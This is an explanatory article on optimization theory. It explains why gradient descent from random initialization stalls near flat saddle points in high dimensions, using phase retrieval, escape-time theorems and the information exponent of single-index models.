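# Why gradient descent started at random stalls near flat saddle points in high dimensions

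## What does it mean for training to stall near a flat saddle?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output for each input, until its outputs match a set of examples. A loss function measures the mismatch. Gradient descent, the method behind almost all such training, repeatedly computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Often the loss hardly changes for a long time, which is called a plateau, and then falls quickly. One cause is a saddle point near the starting weights, meaning a point where the loss is level in nearly every direction and falls in only one or a few. When the inputs have many dimensions, random starting weights are nearly always close to such a point. Researchers understand the delay best in models small enough to solve on paper, the simplest of which is a single unit trained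 to find one hidden direction.

### Two losses, two ways down

L(w) is the loss at weights w. One step of gradient descent replaces w with w − η∇L(w). The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss along each weight, and the step size η, or learning rate, scales how far the weights move.

L can stand for either of two averages, and a result that holds for one may fail for the other. The population loss is the average over the whole data distribution. The empirical loss is the average over a training set of n examples, and it is the only one anyone can compute for a real task. Theorists like the population loss because it often has a short formula when the data distribution is simple.

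Each average corresponds to a different algorithm. Full-batch gradient descent follows the empirical loss and reuses all n examples at every step. Online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD) takes one fresh example at each step, updates the weights using its gradient, and then discards it. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) compare the two on the kind of problem described below in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. A single-example gradient equals the population gradient plus an error that averages to zero, so online SGD acts like gradient descent on the population loss with added noise, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*.

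### Saddles, strict and degenerate

A stationary point is a set of weights at which the gradient is zero. *Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) points out that basic gradient descent never moves if it starts exactly on one. Close to a stationary point it moves slowly, because the length of each step is proportional to the size of the gradient.

The gradient is zero at minima, maxima and saddles, so we need the curvature to tell them apart. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The point is a local minimum if all the eigenvalues are positive, a local maximum if all are negative, and a saddle if some are positive and others negative.

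The function f(x, y) = x² − y² has zero gradient at the origin. Its Hessian there has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the surface curves up along x and down along y. With learning rate η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1.2. Starting from y = 0.001, it reaches y = 1 in 38 steps, and halving the initial y adds only four. The origin is a strict saddle, meaning a stationary point with at least one direction of negative curvature.

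The function f = x² − y⁴ also has a stationary point at the origin with a way down along y, but the Hessian's eigenvalues there are 2 and 0. Gradient descent with the same step size adds 0.4y³ to y at each step, which is less than a billionth at y = 0.001. Getting from there to y = 1 takes about 1.25 million steps, and starting twice as close to the origin takes four times as long. The origin is a degenerate saddle because gradient descent can leave it downhill but the Hessian there has no negative eigenvalue. Furman and colleagues give the general rule that escape time grows with the logarithm of the inverse starting distance at a strict saddle, and with a power of it at a degenerate one.

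If we add a variable z that doesn't appear in x² − y², the loss has neither slope nor curvature along z, so z is a flat direction. With thousands of such variables, the saddle is still strict and y still grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, but a random starting vector of fixed length has hardly any of that length along y. A "flat saddle" in high dimension usually means a saddle like this, with one direction that lowers the loss and a great many flat ones.

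We use the more common definition of a strict saddle, which requires at least one negative eigenvalue. Anandkumar and Ge, in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization* (2016), use "strict" only for points with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and call a point with only negative and zero eigenvalues "degenerate".

Strictness helps, but it doesn't guarantee that gradient descent escapes saddles quickly. Ge and colleagues proved in 2015 that gradient descent with added noise gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps if a robust version of the strict-saddle condition holds. Du, Jin and colleagues showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) that gradient descent without noise can need exponentially many steps to get past all the saddles in its way, even from a fairly natural random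 start.

### The running example: phase retrieval

In a single-index model, the label y depends on the input x only through its projection onto one hidden direction w*, a vector of length 1. Let the d coordinates of x be independent standard Gaussians. Phase retrieval is the case where the label is the square of the projection, y = (w*·x)². The name comes from X-ray crystallography, where detectors record a wave's intensity but not its phase, and the task is to reconstruct the specimen from intensities alone.

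The learner is a single unit of the same form, with output (w·x)² and a weight vector w that also has length 1. The algorithm rescales w to length 1 after each step, so training only has to find the direction of w.

The overlap m = w·w* measures success. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 0 means no information about the hidden direction and 1 or −1 means found (squaring removes the sign, so both are perfect). The projections w·x and w*·x are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation m. The fourth power of each averages 3, and the product of their squares averages 1 + 2m². Half the squared error therefore averages

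L = ½(3 + 3 − 2(1 + 2m²)) = 2(1 − m²).

The population loss depends on the d weights only through one number. It reaches its maximum, 2, at every vector perpendicular to w*. *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent on Non-Convex Losses from High-Dimensional Inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) calls the set of these vectors the equator of the sphere. There the Hessian along the sphere has a single negative eigenvalue, −4, in the direction of w*, and its other eigenvalues are zero. So the points on the equator are both maxima and strict saddles.

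If the length of w is free, the loss resembles the toy function even more closely. *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2018) derives the population gradient for that case and finds saddles at every vector of length 1/√3 perpendicular to w*. Differentiating that gradient at these saddles gives curvature 2 along w, −2 along w*, and 0 in the other d − 2 directions, the same as x² − y² with d − 2 extra variables that don't affect its value.

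Some papers use inputs with variance 1/d and weights of length √d. This leaves w·x and the loss unchanged, so only the step size needs converting. A step size γ in that convention corresponds to η = γ/d here.

A random weight vector has an overlap of roughly 1/√d. Theorists define weak recovery as the overlap reaching a fixed value above zero that does not shrink as d grows. The definition has to involve growing d because an overlap of 0.1 is what a random guess gives at d = 100, but is a hundred times what a random guess gives at d = 1,000,000. Strong recovery means that the overlap tends to 1 or −1. The search phase is the part of training before weak recovery, and the descent phase follows it.

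### What a run looks like

Ben Arous and colleagues simulated phase retrieval by online SGD with d = 3000 and 300,000 examples. From random starts, the runs used almost all of the examples to reach a noticeable overlap, and the four runs they plotted took visibly different paths through that stage. When they repeated the experiment from a warm start at overlap m = 0.5, the overlap quickly climbed to 1 and the runs stayed close to the curve predicted from the population loss.

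The loss formula accounts for the shape of the curve. At d = 3000 a typical starting overlap is 0.018.

| Overlap m | Loss 2(1 − m²) | Slope along the sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 0.018 | 1.999 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | 1.995 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.92 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 1.57 |

Between the first and third rows, the overlap grows more than fivefold while the loss drops by one percent, so the loss alone barely shows the progress. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern in full-batch runs with d between 100 and 1000, ten examples per dimension and a step size of 0.1. The error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of iterations while the component of the weights along w* grew exponentially. The error then shrank geometrically, and the estimate was accurate to five digits within about 200 iterations.

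The loss can also drop a little before the plateau without the weights aligning with w*. If the length of the weights is free to change, it adjusts first. In phase retrieval, this adjustment lowers the loss from 2 to 4/3 for a unit that starts at length 1, while the overlap stays near zero.

### "Escaping mediocrity"

The phrase "escaping mediocrity" comes from the title of a paper by Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2024), first circulated in May 2023. A learner is in mediocrity while its overlap is still about as small as a random guess's, and it escapes by building up a significant overlap. The paper compares the landscape to a flat golf course with a single hole. It measures escape by the exit time, the moment when the loss above the noise floor has dropped by a chosen fraction of its starting value.

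The golf course is a slight exaggeration. A ball on level ground stays put, but here the slope is zero only exactly on the equator. Everywhere else there is a pull towards w*, and training is slow because that pull is faint.

Others soon adopted the phrase. *On Single Index Models beyond Gaussian Data* (2023) extends the analysis to non-Gaussian inputs and concludes that training "spends most of its time escaping the mediocrity". Kovačević and colleagues still use it in 2026.

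### Three other reasons for a flat loss curve

A bad local minimum also produces a flat loss curve, but training has to go uphill to escape it. Furman and colleagues describe the standard estimate that the escape time grows like exp(Δ/ε), where Δ is the height of the barrier and ε is the strength of the noise in training. A saddle has no such barrier. In phase retrieval, the population loss has no bad local minima, since its slope vanishes only at m = 0 and m = ±1.

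The same paper shows how severe a stall can be without them. It studies tree tensor networks, models that combine inputs through a tree of multilinear maps, and proves that every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a global one, for any target such a network can represent. One such target is parity, which is whether the number of ones among N input bits is odd. At a natural half-learned point for parity, moving the weights a small distance r lowers the loss by at most a constant times r to the power N/2 + 1, or r¹⁷ for 32 bits. Furman and colleagues caution that such flatness may not make escape slow when training with noise, because a random path might lead down.

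A step size that is too small stretches the whole loss curve, so halving η roughly doubles the number of steps both on the plateau and in the fall. Near a saddle, by contrast, raising d with η fixed in full-batch training lengthens the plateau, while the fall takes about as long as before. Larger steps can't simply remove the plateau. For online SGD on noiseless phase retrieval, Arnaboldi and colleagues find that learning happens only if η is below 1/(6d).

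The loss curve can also flatten near the minimum, during a slow final approach. The overlap distinguishes the two cases, since it is near 0 in a search-phase stall and near its final value in the final approach. Noise in the labels can also keep online SGD slightly above the minimum unless the step size shrinks. The last stage is quick in plain phase retrieval, but it can be slow in other settings. *Fast Escape, Slow Convergence* (Braun, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies inputs whose variances fall off as a power law. Escape from low overlap was fast there, and the slow part came afterwards, with the directions of low variance learned last.

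### Measuring the stall

The length of a stall can be measured in steps or in examples. In online SGD the two counts are equal, since each step uses one new example. In full-batch training they differ, because every step reuses the same examples. Kovačević and colleagues ran full-batch training on a version of phase retrieval with large labels cut off, using ten examples per dimension at every d, and the number of steps needed to reach a given overlap grew in proportion to log d.

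How each step count grows with d matters more than its value at any one size, and a guarantee of "polynomially many steps" can greatly overstate that growth. For phase retrieval, Chen and colleagues calculated that a general theorem about escaping strict saddles allows on the order of d³ steps, while their own analysis gives order log d.

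## Why does a random start land near a stationary point, and why does flatness grow with dimension?

Without prior information about w*, no choice of starting direction is better than a random one. In high dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to w*, whatever the target. In phase retrieval, though not for every target, the loss has zero slope along the sphere at vectors perpendicular to w*.

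### The overlap of a random start

Let w be a random unit vector, with all directions equally likely, and choose the axes so that w* points along the first one. The overlap m is then the first coordinate of w. The squares of the d coordinates add to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, so the average of m² is 1/d. A typical overlap is therefore about 1/√d in size, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

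The random start w can be written as a vector of d independent standard Gaussians divided by its length. That length is close to √d when d is large, so m is distributed approximately as a standard Gaussian divided by √d.

Much larger overlaps are very rare. A thin slice of the sphere at latitude φ, the angle above the equator, is a lower-dimensional sphere of radius cos φ, and its share of the total area is proportional to (cos φ) to the power d − 2. On a globe, where d = 3, this share falls slowly towards the pole, and the overlap is spread evenly between −1 and 1. When d is in the thousands, the high power means that almost all the area lies in a thin band around the equator. Andrews (2010), in *High-Dimensional Measures and Geometry*, uses the inequality cos φ ≤ exp(−φ²/2) to bound the share of the area beyond latitude φ on one side by 0.63 exp(−(d − 2)φ²/2). Since the overlap m = sin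 φ is never larger than φ, the chance that it exceeds t in either direction is at most about exp(−dt²/2).

| d | Typical overlap | Angle between w and w* | Bound on the chance of an overlap beyond ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 84.3° | 0.61 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 89.4° | 2 × 10⁻²² |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 89.94° | 10⁻²¹⁷¹ |

The bound is loose when d is small (the true chance at d = 100 is 0.32), but this hardly matters for the larger values of d in the table. Guessing again doesn't help much, because reaching an overlap of 0.5 would take at least 270,000 guesses on average at d = 100, and more than 10⁵⁴⁰ at d = 10,000.

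About one random start in ten has an overlap less than an eighth of 1/√d. The convergence theorem of Chen and colleagues requires a starting overlap of at least 1/√(d log d). They show that the probability of meeting this condition tends to one as d grows, but the convergence is slow. By the Gaussian approximation, about a fifth of random starts still miss it at d = 1,000,000. The condition is only sufficient, so these runs can still succeed.

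A random vector is also nearly perpendicular to many directions at once. *The Multiscale Single-Index Model* (2026) proves that, with high probability, none of the vector's d coordinates is larger than a constant times √(log d/d). So a learner that could align with any of d hidden directions still starts close to none of them. Brito (2026), in *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs*, finds the same for a unit that can learn any one of many hidden features.

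### The landscape on the sphere

Keep the length of w at 1 and let θ be the angle between w and w*, so that m = cos θ. The population loss for phase retrieval is then

L = 2(1 − m²) = 2 sin²θ.

Its slope with respect to θ is 4 sin θ cos θ, so the gradient along the sphere has length 4|m|√(1 − m²). This length is zero at m = 0 and m = ±1, and peaks at 2 when θ is 45°. At a random start it is about 4/√d, which is 0.4 at d = 100, 0.04 at d = 10,000 and 0.004 at d = 1,000,000.

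The gradient always lies in the plane that contains w and w*, so gradient descent on the population loss follows a single great circle towards w* or −w*, whichever is nearer. The dimension d affects this path only by setting the starting angle.

The second derivative with respect to θ is 4 cos 2θ, so the curvature on the equator is −4. The other d − 2 directions on the sphere run along the equator and are perfectly flat. Arnaboldi and colleagues count d − 1 zero eigenvalues because their d × d Hessian also includes the direction of w, which leaves the sphere.

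A random start lies slightly off the equator, where the curvature is 4(2m² − 1) towards w* and 4m² in each of the other d − 2 directions. With m² = 1/d, those other directions curve upwards by 4/d, which is four millionths at d = 1,000,000. They curve upwards because a straight step in any of them takes w closer to the equator and reduces its overlap with w*. All d − 1 curvatures add up to zero when m² = 1/d, so a step of fixed length in a random direction from such a point leaves the loss unchanged on average.

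### Maximum or saddle?

On the sphere, the equator is a ridge of maxima, but its points count as strict saddles because the definition requires only a direction of negative curvature.

The upward direction appears once the length of w is free to change. The averages from before become 3|w|⁴ for the fourth power of w·x, 3 for the fourth power of w*·x, and |w|² + 2(w·w*)² for the product of the squares. The average squared error is therefore

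3|w|⁴ − 2|w|² − 4(w·w*)² + 3,

and L is half of it. Split w into a component a along w* and a perpendicular part of length b, so that |w|² = a² + b². Then

L = ½[3(a² + b²)² − 6a² − 2b² + 3],

with slopes 6a(|w|² − 1) along a and 2b(3|w|² − 1) along b. Both slopes have to vanish at a stationary point. If a and b were both non-zero, |w|² would have to equal 1 and 1/3 at once, which is impossible. That leaves three cases:

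- If a = b = 0, w is at the origin, where L = 3/2. The loss curves down in every direction, by −6 along w* and by −2 along the rest, so this is a local maximum.
- If b = 0 and a = ±1, w equals w* or −w*, where L = 0. These are the solutions.
- If a = 0 and b² = 1/3, w is perpendicular to w* and has length 1/√3, or about 0.58. Here L = 4/3.

In the last case, the second derivative is −4 along a and 4 along b. Rotating w within the space perpendicular to w* changes neither a nor b, so the loss is exactly flat in the remaining d − 2 directions. Chen and colleagues found the same saddles, with curvatures half as large because their loss is a quarter of the squared error. Li, Tang and Wakin (2019) find the same stationary points and curvatures in matrix form in *The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk*.

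The equator of the unit sphere is no longer stationary, since the loss there falls at a rate of 4 as w gets shorter. This slope has no effect on gradient descent on the sphere only because the algorithm resets the length of w after every step.

The same shape appears if we replace the squared error by the absolute error, which is less sensitive to outliers. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) shows that the population loss still has a sphere of saddles perpendicular to w*, now at length 0.44. The curvature there is about 1.6 along w, −1.6 along w*, and zero in the other d − 2 directions.

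### The length settles first

When the length is free, it settles before the direction does because the loss is much steeper along the length than along the sphere. At a random start of length 1, the slope along the length is close to 4 for every d, while the slope along the sphere is about 4/√d. At d = 1,000,000, the first slope is about a thousand times the second, although moving along the length doesn't improve the direction.

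The length of w shrinks because w points in the wrong direction. If w is perpendicular to w*, the unit's output is independent of the label. A long w then adds large errors, while a very short one predicts almost zero for every example and misses the average label, which is 1. With a = 0, the loss is ½(3b⁴ − 2b² + 3), which is smallest at b² = 1/3. The saddles have this length, so gradient descent moves directly toward them.

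Chen and colleagues derive update rules that determine how quickly a and b change. Adjusted to the scale of L, these rules multiply a by 1 + 6η(1 − |w|²) and b by 1 + 2η(1 − 3|w|²) in one step with learning rate η. The example here uses η = 0.05, d = 1,000,000, and a start with length 1 and overlap 0.001.

| Step | Length of w | Overlap m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 1.474 |
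| 5 | 0.64 | 0.003 | 1.341 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.007 | 1.334 |

Within ten steps, the loss is within 0.001 of its value at the saddle. The overlap has grown nearly sevenfold but is still too small to affect the loss noticeably. Gradient descent has only fitted the unit's length to a direction that is still wrong.

If the starting length is below 1/√3, the length grows instead of shrinking, and the loss ends up at the same plateau.

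### Three ways in which the start gets flatter

The curve L = 2(1 − m²) is the same in every dimension. People who say the landscape gets flatter as d grows may mean any of three things, which aren't always true together.

The number of flat directions is d − 2, which is nearly all of them when d is large. They don't slow gradient descent on the population loss, because the gradient has no component along them. A warm start at m = 0.5 has as many flat directions as a random start, yet it improves immediately. Flat directions matter when something pushes the weights along them, as the noise in online SGD does.

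A network with several units has slightly fewer flat directions per unit. Suppose the network averages the outputs of p units, each computing (w_j·x)². Its population loss depends on the weights only through their lengths, their overlaps with w* and their overlaps with one another. At a random start, all these overlaps are about 1/√d, so w* and w_1 to w_p are nearly perpendicular and span p + 1 dimensions. If one unit moves in a direction perpendicular to all of these vectors, no length or overlap changes to first order. Arnaboldi and colleagues therefore count d − p − 1 flat directions for each unit, which again gives d − 2 for a single unit. With d = 10,000 and p = 10, each unit has 9,989. Eliminating them would take nearly as many units as input dimensions, and having many units raises the largest starting overlap only slightly.

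The height of the plateau depends on the network's width p. If all the units have length 1 and are perpendicular to w* and to each other, Arnaboldi and colleagues' formula for the loss reduces to 1 + 1/p. A very wide network at this point predicts close to the average label for every input, so its loss is close to 1, which is half the variance of the labels.

"Flatter" can also refer to the slope at the start, which is what slows down gradient descent on the population loss. This slope depends on the target as well as on d. Suppose the label is w*·x instead of its square, and the learner outputs w·x. Half the average squared error is then 1 − m, whose slope along the sphere is √(1 − m²), or almost exactly 1 at a random start in high dimensions. There are still d − 2 flat directions and a starting overlap of about 1/√d, but there is no stationary point at m = 0 and no stall. For targets where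 the loss starts to fall only with the third power of m, the slope at the start shrinks like 1/d, much faster than in phase retrieval.

Finally, as d grows, more of the sphere lies near the equator. The region with an overlap between −0.1 and 0.1 covers 10% of the sphere at d = 3, 23% at d = 10 and 68% at d = 100. At d = 10,000 it covers all but a fraction of about 10⁻²³. Ben Arous and colleagues call the equator the region of maximal entropy for this reason. This concentration holds for every target, but it produces a plateau only when the loss also has no slope at m = 0.

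### The landscape with finite data

The flat directions make it harder to tell how much of this shape survives in the empirical loss, because sampling error barely affects a curvature of −4 but can give an exactly flat direction positive or negative curvature. Li and colleagues point out that the earlier general theorem for carrying a landscape over from the population loss to the empirical loss doesn't apply here, because it rules out zero eigenvalues of the Hessian at stationary points. They prove a version that allows them, provided that the lowest eigenvalue is either clearly positive or clearly negative wherever the population slope is small. If the empirical gradient and Hessian are close enough to the population ones, every saddle of the empirical loss near a strict saddle of the population loss is also strict, and no new local minimum appears there.

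For phase retrieval with squared error, *A Geometric Analysis of Phase Retrieval* (2016) showed that every point either has a large gradient, has a direction of negative curvature, or lies close to a solution. The analysis needed on the order of d log³ d examples. *Nearly optimal bounds for the global geometric landscape of phase retrieval* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to order d log d.

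The result fails for the absolute error, whose empirical version has kinks. Wang and colleagues prove that for any fixed d of at least 4, the empirical loss has a false local minimum with probability above 0.136, however large n is. These minima sit close to the saddles of the population loss. A one-dimensional example from the same paper shows how they arise. It adds c|t| to −t², where c is the average of n standard Gaussian numbers. When c is positive, which happens half the time, the maximum at t = 0 becomes a small, sharp dip. With n = 10,000, c is typically about 0.01, so the dip extends 0.005 on each side and is only 0.000025 deep. A gradient step of ordinary size could jump over it, so such false minima needn't trap gradient descent in practice.

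### Saddles of random functions

Another argument connects high dimension with saddles without involving a hidden direction. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) calculated the average number of stationary points of a smooth random function of d variables, sorted by height and by the share of Hessian eigenvalues that are negative. The eigenvalues at a stationary point follow a semicircle-shaped distribution, whose shift depends on the point's height. At low points, the whole semicircle lies above zero, so these points are minima. At higher points, more of the semicircle lies below zero, so a larger share of the directions leads down. By their formulas, only a fraction of about e⁻ᵈ of all stationary points are minima.

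In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014), Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues applied this to neural networks. They argued that bad local minima should be exponentially rare and that saddles are the main obstacle to training. To test this, they searched for stationary points of small networks with one hidden layer, trained on shrunken images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. Points with a higher loss had a larger share of negative eigenvalues, as the theory predicts, but the eigenvalues didn't follow a semicircle distribution.

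That evidence is weaker than it looked. The search used Newton's method, which can also stop where the gradient isn't zero if the Hessian has no curvature along the gradient. In *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) first ran a method of this type on a linear network, whose stationary points are known exactly, and it found them. On a non-linear network with the same architecture and data, no run converged as it should when approaching a stationary point. The relation between loss and negative eigenvalues still looked much like the one reported in 2014, so that pattern can appear even when the points found aren't stationary.

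The theory rests on assumptions that nobody has checked for practical networks. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, name two of them: independence between variables and redundancy among parameters. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) also presents the link between high loss and saddles as needing "quite strong assumptions". Even for random functions, the number of stationary points depends on the size of the region. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, prove that the average number falls exponentially if the region's volume grows too slowly with d.

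Even if the argument holds for real networks, it wouldn't explain the stall in phase retrieval, because it is mainly about the signs of the curvature. Dauphin and colleagues infer plateaus from it because the shifted semicircle puts many eigenvalues near zero, but it also puts a fixed share of them well below zero. When a fifth are negative, the most negative one is a third as large in magnitude as the most positive one. By the symmetry argument used for the overlap, a random displacement from such a saddle has about √0.2, or 45%, of its length in the downhill directions, whatever the value of d. Phase retrieval has only one downhill direction, so the share is 1/√d.

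The number of stationary points also doesn't determine whether training starts near one. In Bray and Dean's random function, the typical slope at a random point is proportional to √d, while the curvatures stay the same size as d grows. Reaching a stationary point therefore means travelling a distance of order √d, which is also the distance over which the function changes substantially. In phase retrieval, by contrast, a random start on a sphere of radius 1 is only about 1/√d from the equator.

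## How long does gradient descent take to leave the flat region?

General theorems guarantee that gradient descent from a random start almost never ends up at a strict saddle, but they don't limit how long it stays nearby. On some functions it needs exponentially many steps to get away. For single-index models, the escape time has an exact formula, which assumes that gradient descent follows the population loss, so the starting point is the only source of randomness.

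### Almost every start escapes eventually

*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2016) proved that gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to any given strict saddle. The start can follow any distribution that has a density. The step size has to be below 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the function's largest curvature anywhere, upward or downward.

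The function x² − y² shows why this happens. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 2η and y by 1 + 2η, so gradient descent converges to the saddle at the origin only if y is exactly 0 at the start. Those starting points form a line, which has no area, so a random start has probability 0 of landing on it. Near a strict saddle of a more complicated function, the points from which gradient descent never leaves lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the space, by the stable manifold theorem. Gradient descent could also reach that surface from far away. But when η is below 1/ℓ, every step is reversible, and reversing steps from a set with no volume gives another set with no volume, so the distant starting points that lead to the surface have no volume either.

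Phase retrieval doesn't quite meet this theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes countably many saddles, but the equator is a continuous set of them. It also assumes bounded curvature, but the loss grows with the fourth power of the length of w, so its curvature has no upper bound. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) relaxed both conditions. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extended the result to gradient descent on curved surfaces such as the sphere. That paper also counts local maxima as strict saddles, so its result covers the equator of the unit sphere.

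None of these theorems gives an upper bound on the escape time. If gradient descent on x² − y² starts at y = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ with η = 0.1, it needs 1,263 steps to reach y = 1, and starting even closer to the line y = 0 takes longer. Ma (2024) warns in *Analysis of global convergence*, a set of lecture slides on phase retrieval, that "almost surely" might mean "takes forever".

### A function that takes exponential time

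*Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* constructs a fairly ordinary function on which gradient descent takes exponential time. Gradient descent passes many strict saddles in a row, and the time it spends at each one brings it closer to the next.

The simplest version has two variables and two saddles. Around the origin the function is −Bx₁² + Ax₂², with constants A > B > 0, so it decreases along x₁. Around (2, 0) it is A(x₁ − 2)² − Bx₂², so it decreases along x₂, towards a minimum at (2, 2).

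Suppose gradient descent starts near the origin and takes t₁ steps to leave along x₁. Each of those steps also shrinks x₂, so by the time gradient descent reaches the saddle at (2, 0), x₂ has been multiplied by (1 − 2ηA)^t₁. Gradient descent must leave this second saddle along x₂, which grows by a factor of only 1 + 2ηB per step. Getting past both saddles therefore takes at least (1 + A/B)t₁ steps.

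With d variables and d saddles in a row, the last coordinate shrinks at every earlier saddle, and gradient descent takes at least (1 + A/B)^(d − 1) steps in total. The proof uses A = e and B = 1, which gives at least 136,000 steps for d = 10 and about 7 × 10¹⁰ for d = 20.

The rest of the construction turns this chain into a smooth function on the whole space. Polynomial pieces join the quadratic regions, and reflecting the function along every axis puts the saddles in the interior and creates 2ᵈ symmetric minima. Gradient descent starts at a uniformly random point in the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. The function's height and derivatives grow only polynomially with d. The minima all lie outside this cube, which is less natural. Du and colleagues believe a similar construction would work with minima inside it, but they leave this open.

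Gradient descent can take exponential time even on a function of two variables. Zuo (2020) constructs an example in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*.

The mechanism behind the chain of saddles doesn't apply to phase retrieval. Gradient descent has only one set of saddles to leave, and the loss is flat along the equator, so nothing shrinks the component of w along w* while gradient descent is near those saddles.

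Du and colleagues also discuss a cruder way to make gradient descent take exponential time, by starting it in an extremely thin band around the line y = 0 of x² − y². If y grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, a start within 1.5⁻ᴺ of the line needs at least N steps to get a distance of 1 away. They dismiss this example because nobody would choose such a start. In high dimensions, a random start also lies in a thin band, around the equator, but that band's width is about 1/√d. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of 1/width, so this band is too wide to cause exponential time.

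### A small random push

Adding a little randomness during training avoids the exponential delay. In *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017) analyse an algorithm that runs ordinary gradient descent until the gradient becomes very small, then moves the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position and continues. It makes another random move only after a fixed number of steps.

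Their theorem concerns points that look like local minima up to a tolerance ε. The slope at such a point is at most ε, and no direction curves down by more than √(ρε), where ρ limits how quickly the curvature changes. The algorithm finds such a point within about ℓ(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps, multiplied by the fourth power of a logarithm that contains d, where f₀ is the starting value and f* the lowest value. Plain gradient descent needs ℓ(f₀ − f*)/ε² steps just to find a point with a small slope, so avoiding saddles adds only the logarithmic factor. The earlier bound by Ge and colleagues grew at least as fast as d⁴.

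The proof compares two points in the ball that differ only along the direction of steepest downward curvature. When gradient descent runs from both, the gap between them grows exponentially, so they can't both stay near the saddle unless the gap starts out tiny. The starting points that get stuck therefore form a thin layer, which Jin and colleagues call a pancake. Its thickness is a small fraction of r/√d, where r is the radius of the ball. A random point in the ball has a component of about r/√d in any given direction, so it usually falls outside the layer.

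On the exponential-time function, perturbed gradient descent takes roughly the same number of steps at every saddle. Du and colleagues ran both plain and perturbed gradient descent with d = 5 and d = 10. With plain gradient descent, each plateau was longer than the last by a constant factor, while with the perturbed version the plateaus were all about the same length.

*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) later extended the guarantee to gradients with sampling noise, with an extra factor of d in the bound if the individual noisy gradients aren't smooth. In *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension*, Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that perturbed gradient descent needs careful tuning to constants that are usually unknown, and that it never settles because the pushes continue near a minimum. They also prove that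 any deterministic method needs on the order of d function values, gradients or similar measurements in the worst case, so doing better requires some randomness. In phase retrieval, the random start can supply that randomness.

### The information exponent

These theorems cover broad classes of functions, so their bounds are loose for any particular function. For a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, the population loss depends only on the overlap m, and the exact escape time follows from how the loss behaves near m = 0.

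Write the label as y = g(w*·x) and the learner's output as g(w·x), where g is a known function and both vectors have length 1. The calculation expands g in Hermite polynomials, which are the natural building blocks for functions of a standard Gaussian number z. The first few are

h₀ = 1, h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The average of hⱼ(z)² is 1, and the average of hᵢ(z)hⱼ(z) is 0 when i and j differ. The expansion is g = c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where the coefficient cⱼ is the average of g(z)hⱼ(z).

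Let u = w*·x and v = w·x, which are standard Gaussians with correlation m. We can write v as mu + √(1 − m²)s, where s is a standard Gaussian independent of u. For a fixed u, the average of v² − 1 is then m²u² + (1 − m²) − 1 = m²(u² − 1). So averaging over s turns h₂(v) into m²h₂(u). The same calculation for v³ − 3v gives m³(u³ − 3u), and in general hⱼ(v) becomes mʲhⱼ(u). The average of hⱼ(u)hⱼ(v) is therefore mʲ, and mixed products average to zero. Half the squared error is then

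L = c₁²(1 − m) + c₂²(1 − m²) + c₃²(1 − m³) + …

The constant c₀ does not appear because the learner matches it for any w. Ben Arous and colleagues derived this formula for the full squared error, so theirs has an extra factor of 2. They defined the information exponent k as the order of the first non-zero term after the constant when the loss is expanded in m around m = 0. When the learner uses the same g as the target, k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero.

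| Target g(z) | Population loss | Information exponent k |
|---|---|---|
| z | 1 − m | 1 |
| z³ | 9(1 − m) + 6(1 − m³) | 1 |
| z² | 2(1 − m²) | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 6(1 − m³) | 3 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 24(1 − m⁴) | 4 |

Polynomials of the same degree can have different exponents. For example, z³ and z³ − 3z both have degree 3, but the loss has a slope at m = 0 only for z³. Two functions common in neural networks, the sigmoid and the rectified linear unit (which outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise), have k = 1. The absolute value |z| has k = 2, like z².

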